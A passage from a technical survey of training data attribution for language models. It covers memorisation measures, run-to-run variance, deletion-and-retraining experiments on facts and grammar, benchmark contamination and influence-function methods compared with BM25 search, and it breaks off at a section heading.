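With a random split, the average of TRA over many repetitions is exactly the counterfactual memorisation of x, measured in log-probability and with subsets of half the data. One pair of models therefore gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out, because the result depends on how the records were split and on chance in both training runs.

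One of their experiments tests whether this approach can distinguish memory from guesswork. They created job applications, each with a portal number calculated from the application's details by a rule the text never stated. When the rule was a simple lookup, the models learned it and had memorised almost nothing by the time they performed best on new applications. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models memorised the individual numbers instead. These results average several memorisation scores, including TRA. They illustrate why a reference model should learn the same task. A general language model would fail to predict the numbers in either case, so comparing against it would make a model that had learned the rule appear to have memorised the numbers.

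The researchers made sure that each record's sensitive information was in only one half. This is hard to do for web pages with unknown copies. If any one of four copies is enough to produce the effect, TRA shows the full effect when all four fall in the same half, which happens one time in eight, and no effect otherwise. The expected score of 0.13 in the table is an average over many splits, and no single pair of models produces it. A patient's record with copies in both halves could appear safe because both models had memorised it.

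### Variation between training runs

Every measurement in this section compares what happened in one training run with what would have happened in another, or estimates that comparison. A difference between two models may not be caused by the data that one of them lacked, as Liu and colleagues showed with repeated runs.

Suppose a model writes the ferry sentence in 70% of training runs with the company's page and in 25% of runs without it. The page clearly has an effect, but comparing one model trained with the page to one trained without it shows that effect only about half the time (0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525). In 40% of such pairs, both models write the sentence or neither does, and in 7.5% only the model trained without the page writes it.

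Measuring small effects takes many more training runs. If a model's accuracy on a document typically varies by 5 percentage points from run to run, the difference between one model that saw the document and one that did not has a typical error of 7 points, about twice the score of the stock options articles. With 100 models that saw the document and 300 that did not, the error falls to about 0.6 points. Zhang and colleagues checked the effect of using more models by dividing theirs into separate sets and comparing how each set ranked the documents. The rankings disagreed when each set had only a few models but were nearly the same when each had 96.

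Noise is a more serious problem for leave-one-out. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that it often hides the effect of removing one example, because that effect is usually small. Researchers can reduce the noise by giving both models the same starting weights and the same order of data. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a test of this kind with only 1,024 training sequences from Wikipedia. To measure the effect of removing each of 50 sequences, the researchers used 50 sets of starting conditions and trained 51 models for each, one with all the data and 50 with one sequence missing, which took 2,550 training runs. More runs would make the result more precise, but if a sequence had exact copies elsewhere in the data, they would mostly confirm that its leave-one-out effect was zero.

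In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) turn the comparison into a statistical test. They train models repeatedly with and without a set of examples and measure how easily the two groups of results can be told apart. If 14 of 20 models write the ferry sentence when trained with the company's page and 5 of 20 write it when trained without the page, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about once in a hundred such experiments. The test works equally well for a group of copies. Doing this directly takes hundreds of training runs, so they also propose an estimate from the gradients of a single run.

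Anyone running such a test must still choose which kind of effect to count. Panda and colleagues compare an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 points with one whose removal raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but someone who retrains once will probably notice only the first, while someone who retrains many times and keeps the best model will care more about the second. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found an example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A document could similarly make a sentence's probability more consistent across runs without raising its average.

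People who find a copied passage usually want to know about the model that wrote it, not about an average over training runs. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes this question from the usual one about averages and proposes fixing all randomness in training, so that only a change in the data can change the model. This removes noise from retraining, but the result may apply only to that run. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping the positions of two images in the training order. One image received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. If two copies of the ferry sentence were swapped in the same way, the higher score could move from the company's page to a hotel's, even though the corpus contained exactly the same documents.

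## Does the model still know a fact when the texts stating it are removed?

A model might output "The boat for Tarn Holm leaves at 9 a.m." even though no document in its training data contains that wording. A span search would find no useful match, but the model could have learned the time from the ferry company's page. To find possible sources of a fact, researchers often ignore the wording and count the documents that mention both of the things the fact connects, such as a poet and his birthplace. These counts predict well which questions a model can answer. But when researchers delete the documents and retrain the model, it can often still answer many of the questions, probably because it also learned the facts from other text.

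### Documents that mention both names

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software that recognises the names of people, places and works. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text this way took about three weeks.

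The counts correlated strongly with accuracy. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the trivia questions that had about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

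Even a perfect count of these documents would not show that they taught the model the answer, because well-known facts also differ from obscure ones in other ways. For example, the web has more pages about Dante in general, including many that mention Florence only indirectly. Counts from five collections of text were also highly correlated (rank correlations of 0.87 or higher), so counts from a corpus that a model never saw would probably predict its accuracy nearly as well.

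Questions about obscure facts might also be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human answers to a second set of questions, and people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. These people had the relevant text in front of them, so the result suggests that the questions were not harder to understand, but the facts could still be harder to learn.

### Adjusting for other causes

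Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to get from correlation to cause without retraining. They tested 32 models that fill in a blank, most of them versions of Google's BERT, with sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in ___". They considered three things that might lead a model to an answer:

- The training data contains the exact sentence with that answer.
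- The answer is the one that most often goes with the sentence's wording, whoever the sentence is about.
- The answer is the one that most often appears with the subject, whatever the sentence asks. For Obama, this is Chicago, although he was born in Honolulu.

The researchers drew a graph of everything they assumed could affect the model's answer, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The variables include the subject, the wording, whether the fact is true, and how many sentences mention both subject and answer. The graph shows which variables are confounders, meaning that they could affect both the suspected cause and the model's answer. The formula for removing their influence is:

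P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z

Here X is the suspected cause, Y is the model's answer and Z is the set of confounders. The term do(X) means that someone sets X from outside, as in an experiment, instead of just observing its value. The formula compares cases with the same confounders, then averages over the comparisons.

For the third possibility, X is whether an answer is the one that appears most often with the subject, and Z is the number of sentences that contain both, grouped into five ranges. A simplified example has only two ranges, each with half of the cases. In the lower range, a model gives the answer that appears most often with the subject 20% of the time and the second most frequent one 10% of the time. In the higher range, it gives them 70% and 40% of the time. The differences are 10 and 30 points, so the estimated effect is their average,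 20 points.

To check whether models were ignoring the question, the researchers added sentences in which the word that appears most often with the subject is usually the wrong answer. For example, the web browser Safari appears most often with Apple, but "Apple" is a poor way to complete "Safari was sold to ___". The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points.

| Model | Exact sentence | Frequent with the wording | Frequent with the subject |
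|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| Average of 25 other BERT models | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

The exact sentence has only a small effect on the model's answer, and this result matters most for span matching. Elazar and colleagues compared a sentence that occurs in the training data with a paraphrase that does not. In one example, the data contains "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta" but not "Alberta, which has the capital city Edmonton", and the model completes both correctly. For factual questions like these, a word-for-word match is therefore little evidence about whether the model could have answered without it.

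The effects behind these averages varied widely by kind of fact. In the 25 BERT models, the effect of the term that appears most often with the subject was 58 points for capitals and 2 points for birthplaces. Untrained models with random weights mostly showed effects near zero. But for how often an answer appears with the wording, some showed effects of about 3.5 points in either direction, so small effects in that column could be due to the method.

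These estimates are reliable only if the causal graph includes every confounder, an assumption that Elazar and colleagues acknowledge and that the data alone can't test. One confounder the graph may omit is whether the subject's name contains the answer. A model can complete "Ferrari 365 is a product of ___" by copying "Ferrari" from the prompt, but Ferrari is probably also the name that appears most often alongside the car's. Adjusting for the number of sentences they share wouldn't show whether the model copied the name or relied on how often the two appeared together in training.

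Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, changed how often the training text mentioned each country. They trained models with 163 million parameters to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models mostly chose the country mentioned more often, which would be France, although Brazil is much larger. This tendency became much weaker when the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often. This supports Elazar and colleagues' view that models use frequency as a shortcut, though the evidence is imperfect because, as the researchers point out, selecting different text also changes its topics.

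The same tendency appeared early in the training of OLMo-2 32B. At the first saved checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 types of question. These included eight of the nine types that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The larger model's training data was not altered, so this result is only a correlation.

### Deleting the documents and retraining

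Kandpal and colleagues also ran a deletion experiment. They chose trivia questions with varying numbers of relevant training documents, meaning those that mentioned both the name in the question and the name in the answer. They deleted all of these documents and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Deletion made little difference on questions that had few, because the original model already did badly on them.

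The deletion removed about 30% of the corpus, and the new model trained for 30% fewer steps. The researchers note that this made it slightly worse overall. To account for this, they looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would do worse on those questions too. A model trained after deleting 30% of the documents at random would have shown how much of the fall came from the smaller corpus.

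*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) kept the amount of text constant. It used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, whose developers published the training data in order. The researchers picked facts that a model first got right at a particular checkpoint and still got right later. They went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced the documents that mentioned both names in the fact with unrelated ones, usually of exactly the same length, and repeated that stretch of training. They ran each condition five times.

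Replacing these documents, between 0.5% and 4.7% of the total, lowered accuracy on the chosen facts. Accuracy still stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer for that kind of fact, so the models were learning much of what they knew from something else. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, between 17% and 44% of the total, the models no longer learned the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the new text had simply made the models worse in general.

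The source of the remaining knowledge is unclear. Nadkarni and colleagues changed only one short stretch of training, so the models may have partly learned the facts from documents in earlier stretches. A model might also infer that a town is in France from two documents that don't mention both, one placing the town in a certain region and the other placing that region in France. Replacing every mention of the town would prevent this inference, but it would also remove almost everything else about the town, so it cannot show which documents made the inference possible.

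Because not every question has two names to search for, the researchers used BM25 to find the thousand most relevant documents for each question and its answer in MMLU, OpenBookQA and SciQ, three widely used multiple-choice tests. Replacing these documents lowered accuracy by 13 to 42 points. Accuracy never fell below 46%, whereas always choosing the most common answer would have scored 25% to 28%. A search based on similar meaning found documents that were less useful, and replacing those lowered accuracy by 4 to 30 points.

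This may be partly because the searches missed the important documents. GPT-5 judged samples of the highest-ranked documents and found that only 10% to 61%, depending on the test and the search method, contained enough information to answer the question. For "What do herpetologists study?", BM25 found a page comparing reptiles with amphibians, which GPT-5 judged insufficient.

This experiment also included a control that Liu and colleagues' deletion study lacked. The researchers repeated the original training stretch unchanged, with the same starting weights and the same documents in the same order. The retrained models answered only 78% to 90% of the chosen multiple-choice questions correctly, because splitting the work between processors introduces small random differences. The falls of 13 to 42 points are measured from these figures.

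### Why researchers also delete random sentences

A fact can also survive deletion because the model learned it in another language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) further trained a small, 572-million-parameter English model on Persian text. They tested it on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, by asking it to choose between the right answer and four plausible wrong ones, so guessing would score 20%.

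The researchers trained several versions of the model, each with different sentences removed from the Persian text. They also trained every version on some English text to keep it from losing what it had already learned.

| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
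| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Subject's sentences replaced with neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0% |
| Without random sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% |

Training on the full Persian corpus raised accuracy by about 21 points. Removing the sentences that named both subject and answer took away about a third of this gain, and removing every sentence that named the subject took away more than two thirds. If a page named Einstein in one sentence and said in the next that he died in Princeton, the first rule would leave both sentences in place. Oji and colleagues think the model learned many facts from context like this. Under the first rule, the model still got right in Persian 30% of the facts it got wrong in English, so it had probably not carried them over from English.

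The last row is needed because removing every sentence about 437 subjects also removes 8.5% of the Persian text, which could lower the score by making the model worse at reading Persian questions. The researchers therefore removed a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that named a subject or an answer. Accuracy didn't fall, so the smaller amount of text can't explain the drop to 32.4%.

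The control does not rule out that the deletions made the model worse at this kind of question in general. The sentences about Einstein and other well-known subjects probably contain more history and geography than random sentences, so losing them could have that effect. Deleting sentences about equally well-known people and places that are not in the test would be a stricter control.

Removing all mentions of a subject also removes its name in Persian, so the model might know the fact but fail to recognise the name. To test this, Oji and colleagues put the names back in sentences that gave no relevant information. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. The model may have learned to associate the names with these uninformative sentences, or the repetition may have harmed it, so this result doesn't show how much the unfamiliar names affected accuracy.

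The model also learned some facts from English text. Without any Persian sentences about the subjects in its training data, it answered 40% of the questions correctly in Persian when it knew the answer in English, and 24% when it did not. For subjects from the Persian-speaking world, it answered only 25% correctly when it knew the answer in English. Half of these subjects appeared fewer than about 300 times in the English data, so the model had little chance to learn about them there.

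### A construction with no examples

Grammar is a more extreme case because a sentence can follow a rule without sharing a fact or name with any other sentence. English speakers can say "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" doesn't normally go with a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a model could learn this construction from training data that didn't contain it.

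One study found 2,448 phrases built like "a beautiful five days" in a corpus of 100 million words, removed them all, and repeated other text to keep the corpus the same size. To pass each test, a model had to prefer a correct phrase to all four faulty versions of it, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days", which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the time, and models trained without the phrases still passed 47%.

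The researchers' search could have missed some examples. To test whether a few would be enough to teach the construction, they replaced 300 of the removed phrases with versions in an ungrammatical word order, and they report that their conclusions did not change. When they replaced all the examples with phrases such as "five beautiful a days", the models learned this invented order less well than other models had learned the real one without seeing any examples of it. Something else in ordinary English evidently helped the models learn the real construction.

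Misra and Mahowald looked for that support in related phrases such as "a few days is all we need", which also treats a plural as a single unit. When they also removed phrases of this kind, the model gave the unseen construction a lower probability. Removing the same amount of other text had much less effect, so the drop was not mainly due to having less data. A span search could not have found any of these sources, because "a few days is all we need" and "a beautiful five days" have no two consecutive words in common.

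*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) extends this to 15 grammatical rules. The researchers used influence functions to choose 60,000 sentences that seemed to support each rule indirectly, then removed them and retrained the models. They report that accuracy fell more than it did after removing a matched random group of sentences, for every rule and in all five models.

Models don't always generalise this well. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) invented new words and added sentences containing them to 16 million words of Wikipedia. For example, a model might read "wug is painting herself" and then have to choose between "wug has devoted herself" and "wug has devoted himself". The researchers repeated such sentences up to 100 times. For some rules, the models failed to learn even when the added sentences had the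 same structure as the test sentences and differed only in the words around the invented one. Less direct clues, such as "wug judges her work", rarely helped.

The two results are compatible. Misra and Mahowald's models had to combine familiar words in an unfamiliar way and had about six times as much text to learn from, while Oba and colleagues' models had to infer the properties of a word that appeared only in the added sentences. An obscure fact is more like the new word, because a few documents may be its only source. Deleting them would then have a large effect, as it would for the ferry's departure time if only one page gave it.

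### Test questions in the training data

Copies of benchmark questions often end up in training data. Yoneda and colleagues' exact search, for instance, flagged 13% of the questions they checked. The number of matches doesn't show how much a model's score depends on them, because the model might have answered many of the questions correctly without seeing the copies.

Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions flagged as having copies in its training data right and 60% of the others. Contamination could explain the difference, but widely copied questions may also be easier or cover better-known facts. If a model retrained without the copies still gets 75% of the flagged questions right, the copies added 5 points on those questions and only about 0.7 points on the whole test. Researchers can avoid the difference in difficulty by adding a randomly chosen half of the questions to the training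 data and comparing the model's scores on the two halves.

The number of copies also matters. In their experiment on comparing countries, Chan and colleagues added sentences in exactly the form of the test questions, with the correct answers. These covered the same countries as the test, so a model could have memorised some of the comparisons. When the sentences made up 0.01% of the training data, about 110,000 tokens, the models still chose mainly by the order of the names in the question. At 0.1%, they began to choose by the countries' actual sizes. A search would have found the test format in both corpora, but only the larger amount taught the models to do the task.

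In Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment, replacing the thousand highest-ranked documents for each SciQ question lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 90% to 48%. Many of those documents were ordinary science pages, which a model is supposed to learn from. BM25 would also have ranked a leaked copy of a question very highly, since the researchers searched for the question and its answer together. The 42-point fall therefore combines the loss of legitimate sources with the loss of any leaked questions. To measure contamination alone, researchers would have to remove only the leaked questions.

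## Can the effect of removal be estimated without retraining?

Deleting text and retraining takes too much computation to repeat for every document in a large corpus. Influence functions are formulas that estimate, from a single trained model, what removing a training example would do. In controlled tests, they find relevant sentences far more often than chance. But they often rank sentences that state a fact below sentences that don't, and most versions get worse when many documents state the same fact. Part of this is error in the estimates, but the rest may arise because the documents that state a fact are not always the ones that cause the model's answer.

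### The formula

Each of the n examples in a training set has a weight of 1/n in the average loss that training tries to reduce. Removing the ferry company's page takes its weight to zero. An influence function works out how the model would respond if the weight fell by a tiny amount, then extends that rate of change in a straight line to zero. For a training example z and an output z′, the estimated rise in the loss on z′ is:

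(1/n) × g(z′)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. For each model parameter, it gives how much the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. g(z′) is the same gradient for the output, and the raised T turns it from a column into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the training loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Removing an example moves the parameters further in directions where the loss is flat than in directions where it is steep, and multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this. A positive result means that the output would become less probable without the example.

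### A model with one parameter

Consider a model that completes "The ferry leaves at" with either "nine" or "ten". Its only parameter, θ, sets the probability of "nine":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Suppose the training data has ten sentences, eight with "nine" and two with "ten". Training then settles at p = 0.8. The gradient is −(1 − p) = −0.2 for a sentence with "nine" and p = 0.8 for one with "ten", and the curvature is p × (1 − p) = 0.16. If one "nine" sentence is missing, the estimated rise in the loss on "nine" is:

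(1/10) × (−0.2) × (1/0.16) × (−0.2) = 0.025

Retraining on the other nine sentences gives p = 7/9 and raises the loss by 0.028, so the estimate is close. If a "ten" sentence is removed instead, the estimated change in loss is −0.1 and the true change is −0.105.

The estimates are much less accurate for a group. Those for the eight "nine" sentences add up to 0.2, but a model retrained without any of them would never write "nine", and its loss would be infinite. Adding copies also lowers each sentence's score. With eighty "nine" sentences and twenty "ten" sentences, each "nine" sentence scores 0.0025 instead of 0.025. That is about right for removing one sentence, but like leave-one-out, it doesn't show how much the group matters.

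### Assumptions that large networks violate

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. If all ten sentences said "nine", even the small model would violate these assumptions, because raising θ would always lower the loss a little more. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) explains that large networks usually violate them too. Developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling, and the loss is often flat in some directions and curves downwards in others.

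Researchers usually add a small constant to the curvature to make the matrix invertible, but this changes what the formula estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* interprets the resulting scores as showing how an already trained model would respond if a sentence had more weight, not what retraining without the sentence would produce.

The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. It has one row and one column for every parameter, so a model with 356 million parameters has a Hessian with more than 10^17 entries. Researchers have to replace it with a simpler approximation, and they often compress the gradients as well.

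### GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC

GradSim ignores the curvature and scores a training example by how similar its gradient is to the output's. It simplifies an earlier method, TracIn, which adds up products of gradients from several checkpoints. Comparing raw gradients can be misleading because some parameters respond to nearly every example. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) found 102 such parameters in a small text classifier. They received more gradient in total than the other 21,000 or so, but hardly changed during training because the gradients from different examples largely cancelled out. Leaving these parameters out of the score improved its results in a deletion test.

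TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients. It finds the directions in which gradients are large across the training sentences and across the test questions, and gives those directions less weight. For example, if every test question has the form "X was born in Y", the questions will have similar gradients because of their shared wording. Without a correction, any training sentence with that wording could get a high score.

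K-FAC approximates the curvature more accurately but requires more computation. It describes each layer's curvature separately, using two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the gradients at the outputs. This assumes that the inputs and gradients vary independently. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it replaces about 18 trillion numbers with 18 million. A variant called EK-FAC corrects the result with another pass through the data, but this hardly changed the rankings in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests.

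### The contest with word search

OLMoTrace ranks documents with BM25, a search score that uses no information about the model. Yet Sindlinger and colleagues cite one study in which BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding documents that state a fact, and another in which it beat TracIn. In a third study, of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, EK-FAC ranked supporting documents in its top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

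These tests count a document as a correct result if it states the fact, even if it didn't cause the model's answer. A model might output that the Tarn Holm ferry leaves at nine because it was trained on the company's page, or because nine is the most common departure time in all the timetables in its training data. BM25 would rank the company's page first in both cases, and even for a model that had never been trained on the page, as long as the page was in the collection being searched.

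*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* points out that when an influential document doesn't state the fact, it is unclear whether the document is meaningful or just noise from a poor method. To find out, researchers need to know which sentences mattered, or remove the high-scoring documents and retrain.

### Scores for sentences known to matter

Sindlinger and colleagues chose sentences that they had reason to think mattered, all sharing a property such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence with that property from the corpus. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left, then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. They then checked whether the influence scores for these questions pointed to the removed sentences. Their largest models had 356 million parameters and learned from up to 5.6 billion tokens.

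For grammar, a model had to give a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", a higher probability than a faulty one, such as "The boy hurt herself". Guessing would score 50%. The table shows each model's accuracy, followed by the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property.

| Correct sentence | Full corpus | Filtered corpus | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
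| The boy hurt himself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| I'm not playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| There are few cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Which girls ran? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and many of its apparent mistakes were related to the construction. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

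BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns ("himself", "herself" and so on), but this is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers ranked training sentences by their score for the correct sentence minus their score for the faulty one. Because the two differ only in the pronoun, this ranking favours training sentences that contain the correct pronoun, such as "himself", and those are the sentences the method was supposed to find. BM25 matched the best influence method on questions like "Which girls ran?" and did worse on the other two constructions.

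The factual tests asked models to choose between up to 60 possible answers. A model got a fact right only if it ranked the correct answer first in all three wordings of the question. Sindlinger and colleagues considered only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the corpus. There were 601 of these in Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and 3,221 in Wikipedia. For each fact the full model got right, the researchers removed every sentence containing both names. They also removed sentences containing only one of the names, unless that name had at least 30,000 mentions.

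Accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% on Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. Models in other studies also kept many facts after researchers deleted the sentences naming both subject and answer.

The Wikipedia model trained on filtered text lost 261 facts, and the small net change implies that it gained about 160 others. The researchers suggest that removing text about Warsaw made the model less likely to give "Warsaw" as a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Chance may also explain some of the gains and losses, because they trained each model only once and gave the two models their data in different orders. If so, some of the 261 facts used to test the influence scores may not have depended on the removed sentences.

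For facts, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both entities on Common Corpus, and at most 26% did on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. These rates are still far above chance, because the researchers had mixed each fact's sentences with five million others.

BM25 did worse than the best influence method, apparently reversing the earlier results, but much of this is due to how the scores were calculated. Subtracting a sentence's score for "Paris is in Germany" from its score for "Paris is in France" cancels the contribution of "Paris", so a sentence about French wine scores about as well as one that mentions Paris. When the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially.

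### Sentences that name only one entity

With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the ten highest-ranked sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Some of the sentences naming only one entity are probably mistakes, but not necessarily all of them. About 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight when the text around it is very short.

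Other sentences that name only one of the two entities may well have contributed. They are much more common than sentences that name both, and a model trained on many sentences about France may become more likely to answer "France". Elazar and colleagues found effects of this kind in older models. The scoring was also stricter than the deletion, because a sentence that named only one entity counted as a miss even if it had been removed before training the second model.

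The 66% could reflect errors, indirect causes or both. Telling them apart would require removing the high-scoring sentences and retraining, which Sindlinger and colleagues did not do.

### Removing the highest-ranked sentences

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* did this for grammar. For each rule, the researchers removed 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. These had the highest EK-FAC scores among sentences that did not contain the construction itself. The researchers chose them using one set of test pairs and measured accuracy on another, so the scores could not simply have been fitted to the final test.

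Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. For individual rules, the difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points. Removing the evidence for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, but on other rules by a median of only 0.3 points.

As a control, the study used BM25 to select the 60,000 sentences whose vocabulary best matched the test pairs. Removing these did less harm than removing the influential sentences, whose BM25 scores were only about half as high. One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." The corresponding test sentences have a relative clause between the subject and "themselves". The ESPN sentence doesn't, but it has the same kind of pronoun referring to the same kind of subject.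 Influence scores evidently identified causes that a search for shared words would have missed.

For five rules, the researchers also removed 60,000 sentences that did contain the construction. This did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. However, the researchers chose these sentences at random instead of taking the most influential ones, and left all the other direct examples in the corpus, so the result doesn't show that direct examples matter less.

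This is good evidence that the scores can identify a group of sentences that matters, but it doesn't show that each score is accurate. The researchers don't claim that the scores predict the size of the drop. Their models were also small, with 67 million parameters, yet the check required 270 of them. The largest drops were generally for rules that the models had barely learned. Nobody has yet shown in the same way that the one-name sentences in Sindlinger and colleagues' results affect factual answers.

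### The tail-patch test

The tail-patch test takes much less compute than retraining. Researchers take the documents that a method ranks highest, train the finished model on them for one more step, and measure how much the probability of the output changes. The reasoning is that if the documents influenced the output, further training on them should affect it more than training on random documents would.

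*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) uses this test to evaluate a method that reverses the usual procedure. The method trains two versions of the model, one to make the output more probable and one to make it less probable, and ranks the training passages by how differently the two versions predict them. The reversal is plausible because swapping the output and the training example in the influence formula gives the same result.

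The table shows the average change in the output's probability, as a percentage of its original value, after one more training step on the highest-ranked passage or the top ten. Gecko searches for passages with a similar meaning.

| Method | Wikipedia, 1 passage | Wikipedia, 10 passages | Novels and other books, 1 passage | Novels and other books, 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
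| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| Bidirectional | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

BM25 did very well on Wikipedia, where the generated sentences shared many words with the training text, but less well on the books, where the researchers were looking for passages in a similar style. TrackStar was hardly better than random on Wikipedia, though the researchers had left out its adjustment for the test questions.

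The test adds text instead of removing it, so it can give the wrong answer about causes. Training on a page about the Tarn Holm ferry would make the ferry sentence more probable even if that page was not in the model's original training data. If the model already gives the sentence a probability of 0.99, more training on the page it learned the sentence from can raise this by only about 1%. The version used here also ignores the direction of the change, so it counts a passage as influential even if the passage makes the output less probable.

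Berdoz and colleagues therefore also checked their results by retraining. They removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages for four generated texts, and the loss on those texts rose more when their method ranked the passages than when BM25, TrackStar or Gecko did. This supports the method, but four texts, all from the model trained on books, are too few to establish that the tail-patch test generally agrees with retraining.

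### Fifty documents about one fact

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how redundancy affects influence scores. They invented facts that no model could have seen, such as that a made-up function always returns a particular value, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents stating them. They varied how many differently worded documents stated each fact. For a fact with N documents, they counted how many of them an attribution method ranked in its top N.

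TRAK, another gradient method, found about 90% of the documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient methods did poorly throughout. Adding unrelated documents in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25 still did well because each function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the documents.

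A low score for each of 50 documents is correct in one respect, because each one's leave-one-out effect is close to zero. A little noise could then push a document below unrelated ones. Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the usual calculation, which averages a document's score over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. The model often predicts these few with confidence, which makes their gradients small, so the better it has learned the fact, the less the sentence stating it contributes to the score. In the one-parameter ferry model, the gradient for "nine" is −0.2 when its probability is 0.8, but only −0.01 when its probability is 0.99.

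The researchers replaced the usual loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). The two gradients are related by:

gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

The new loss therefore removes the factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident. In the ferry model, the gradient for "nine" becomes −1 whatever its probability. The researchers also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and added distractors, a simple gradient comparison found 1% of the right documents without either change. It found 30% with the token limit alone, 35% with the new loss alone and all of them with both. Across six methods and all settings, the two changes together improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points.

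Yu and colleagues also tested removal on an existing set of facts by deleting the documents that each method ranked highest and retraining. Deleting TRAK's choices lowered accuracy by 8% with the usual loss and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. At least part of the poor performance therefore came from failing to find influential documents, rather than from each document having little effect by itself.

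### How far the methods agree

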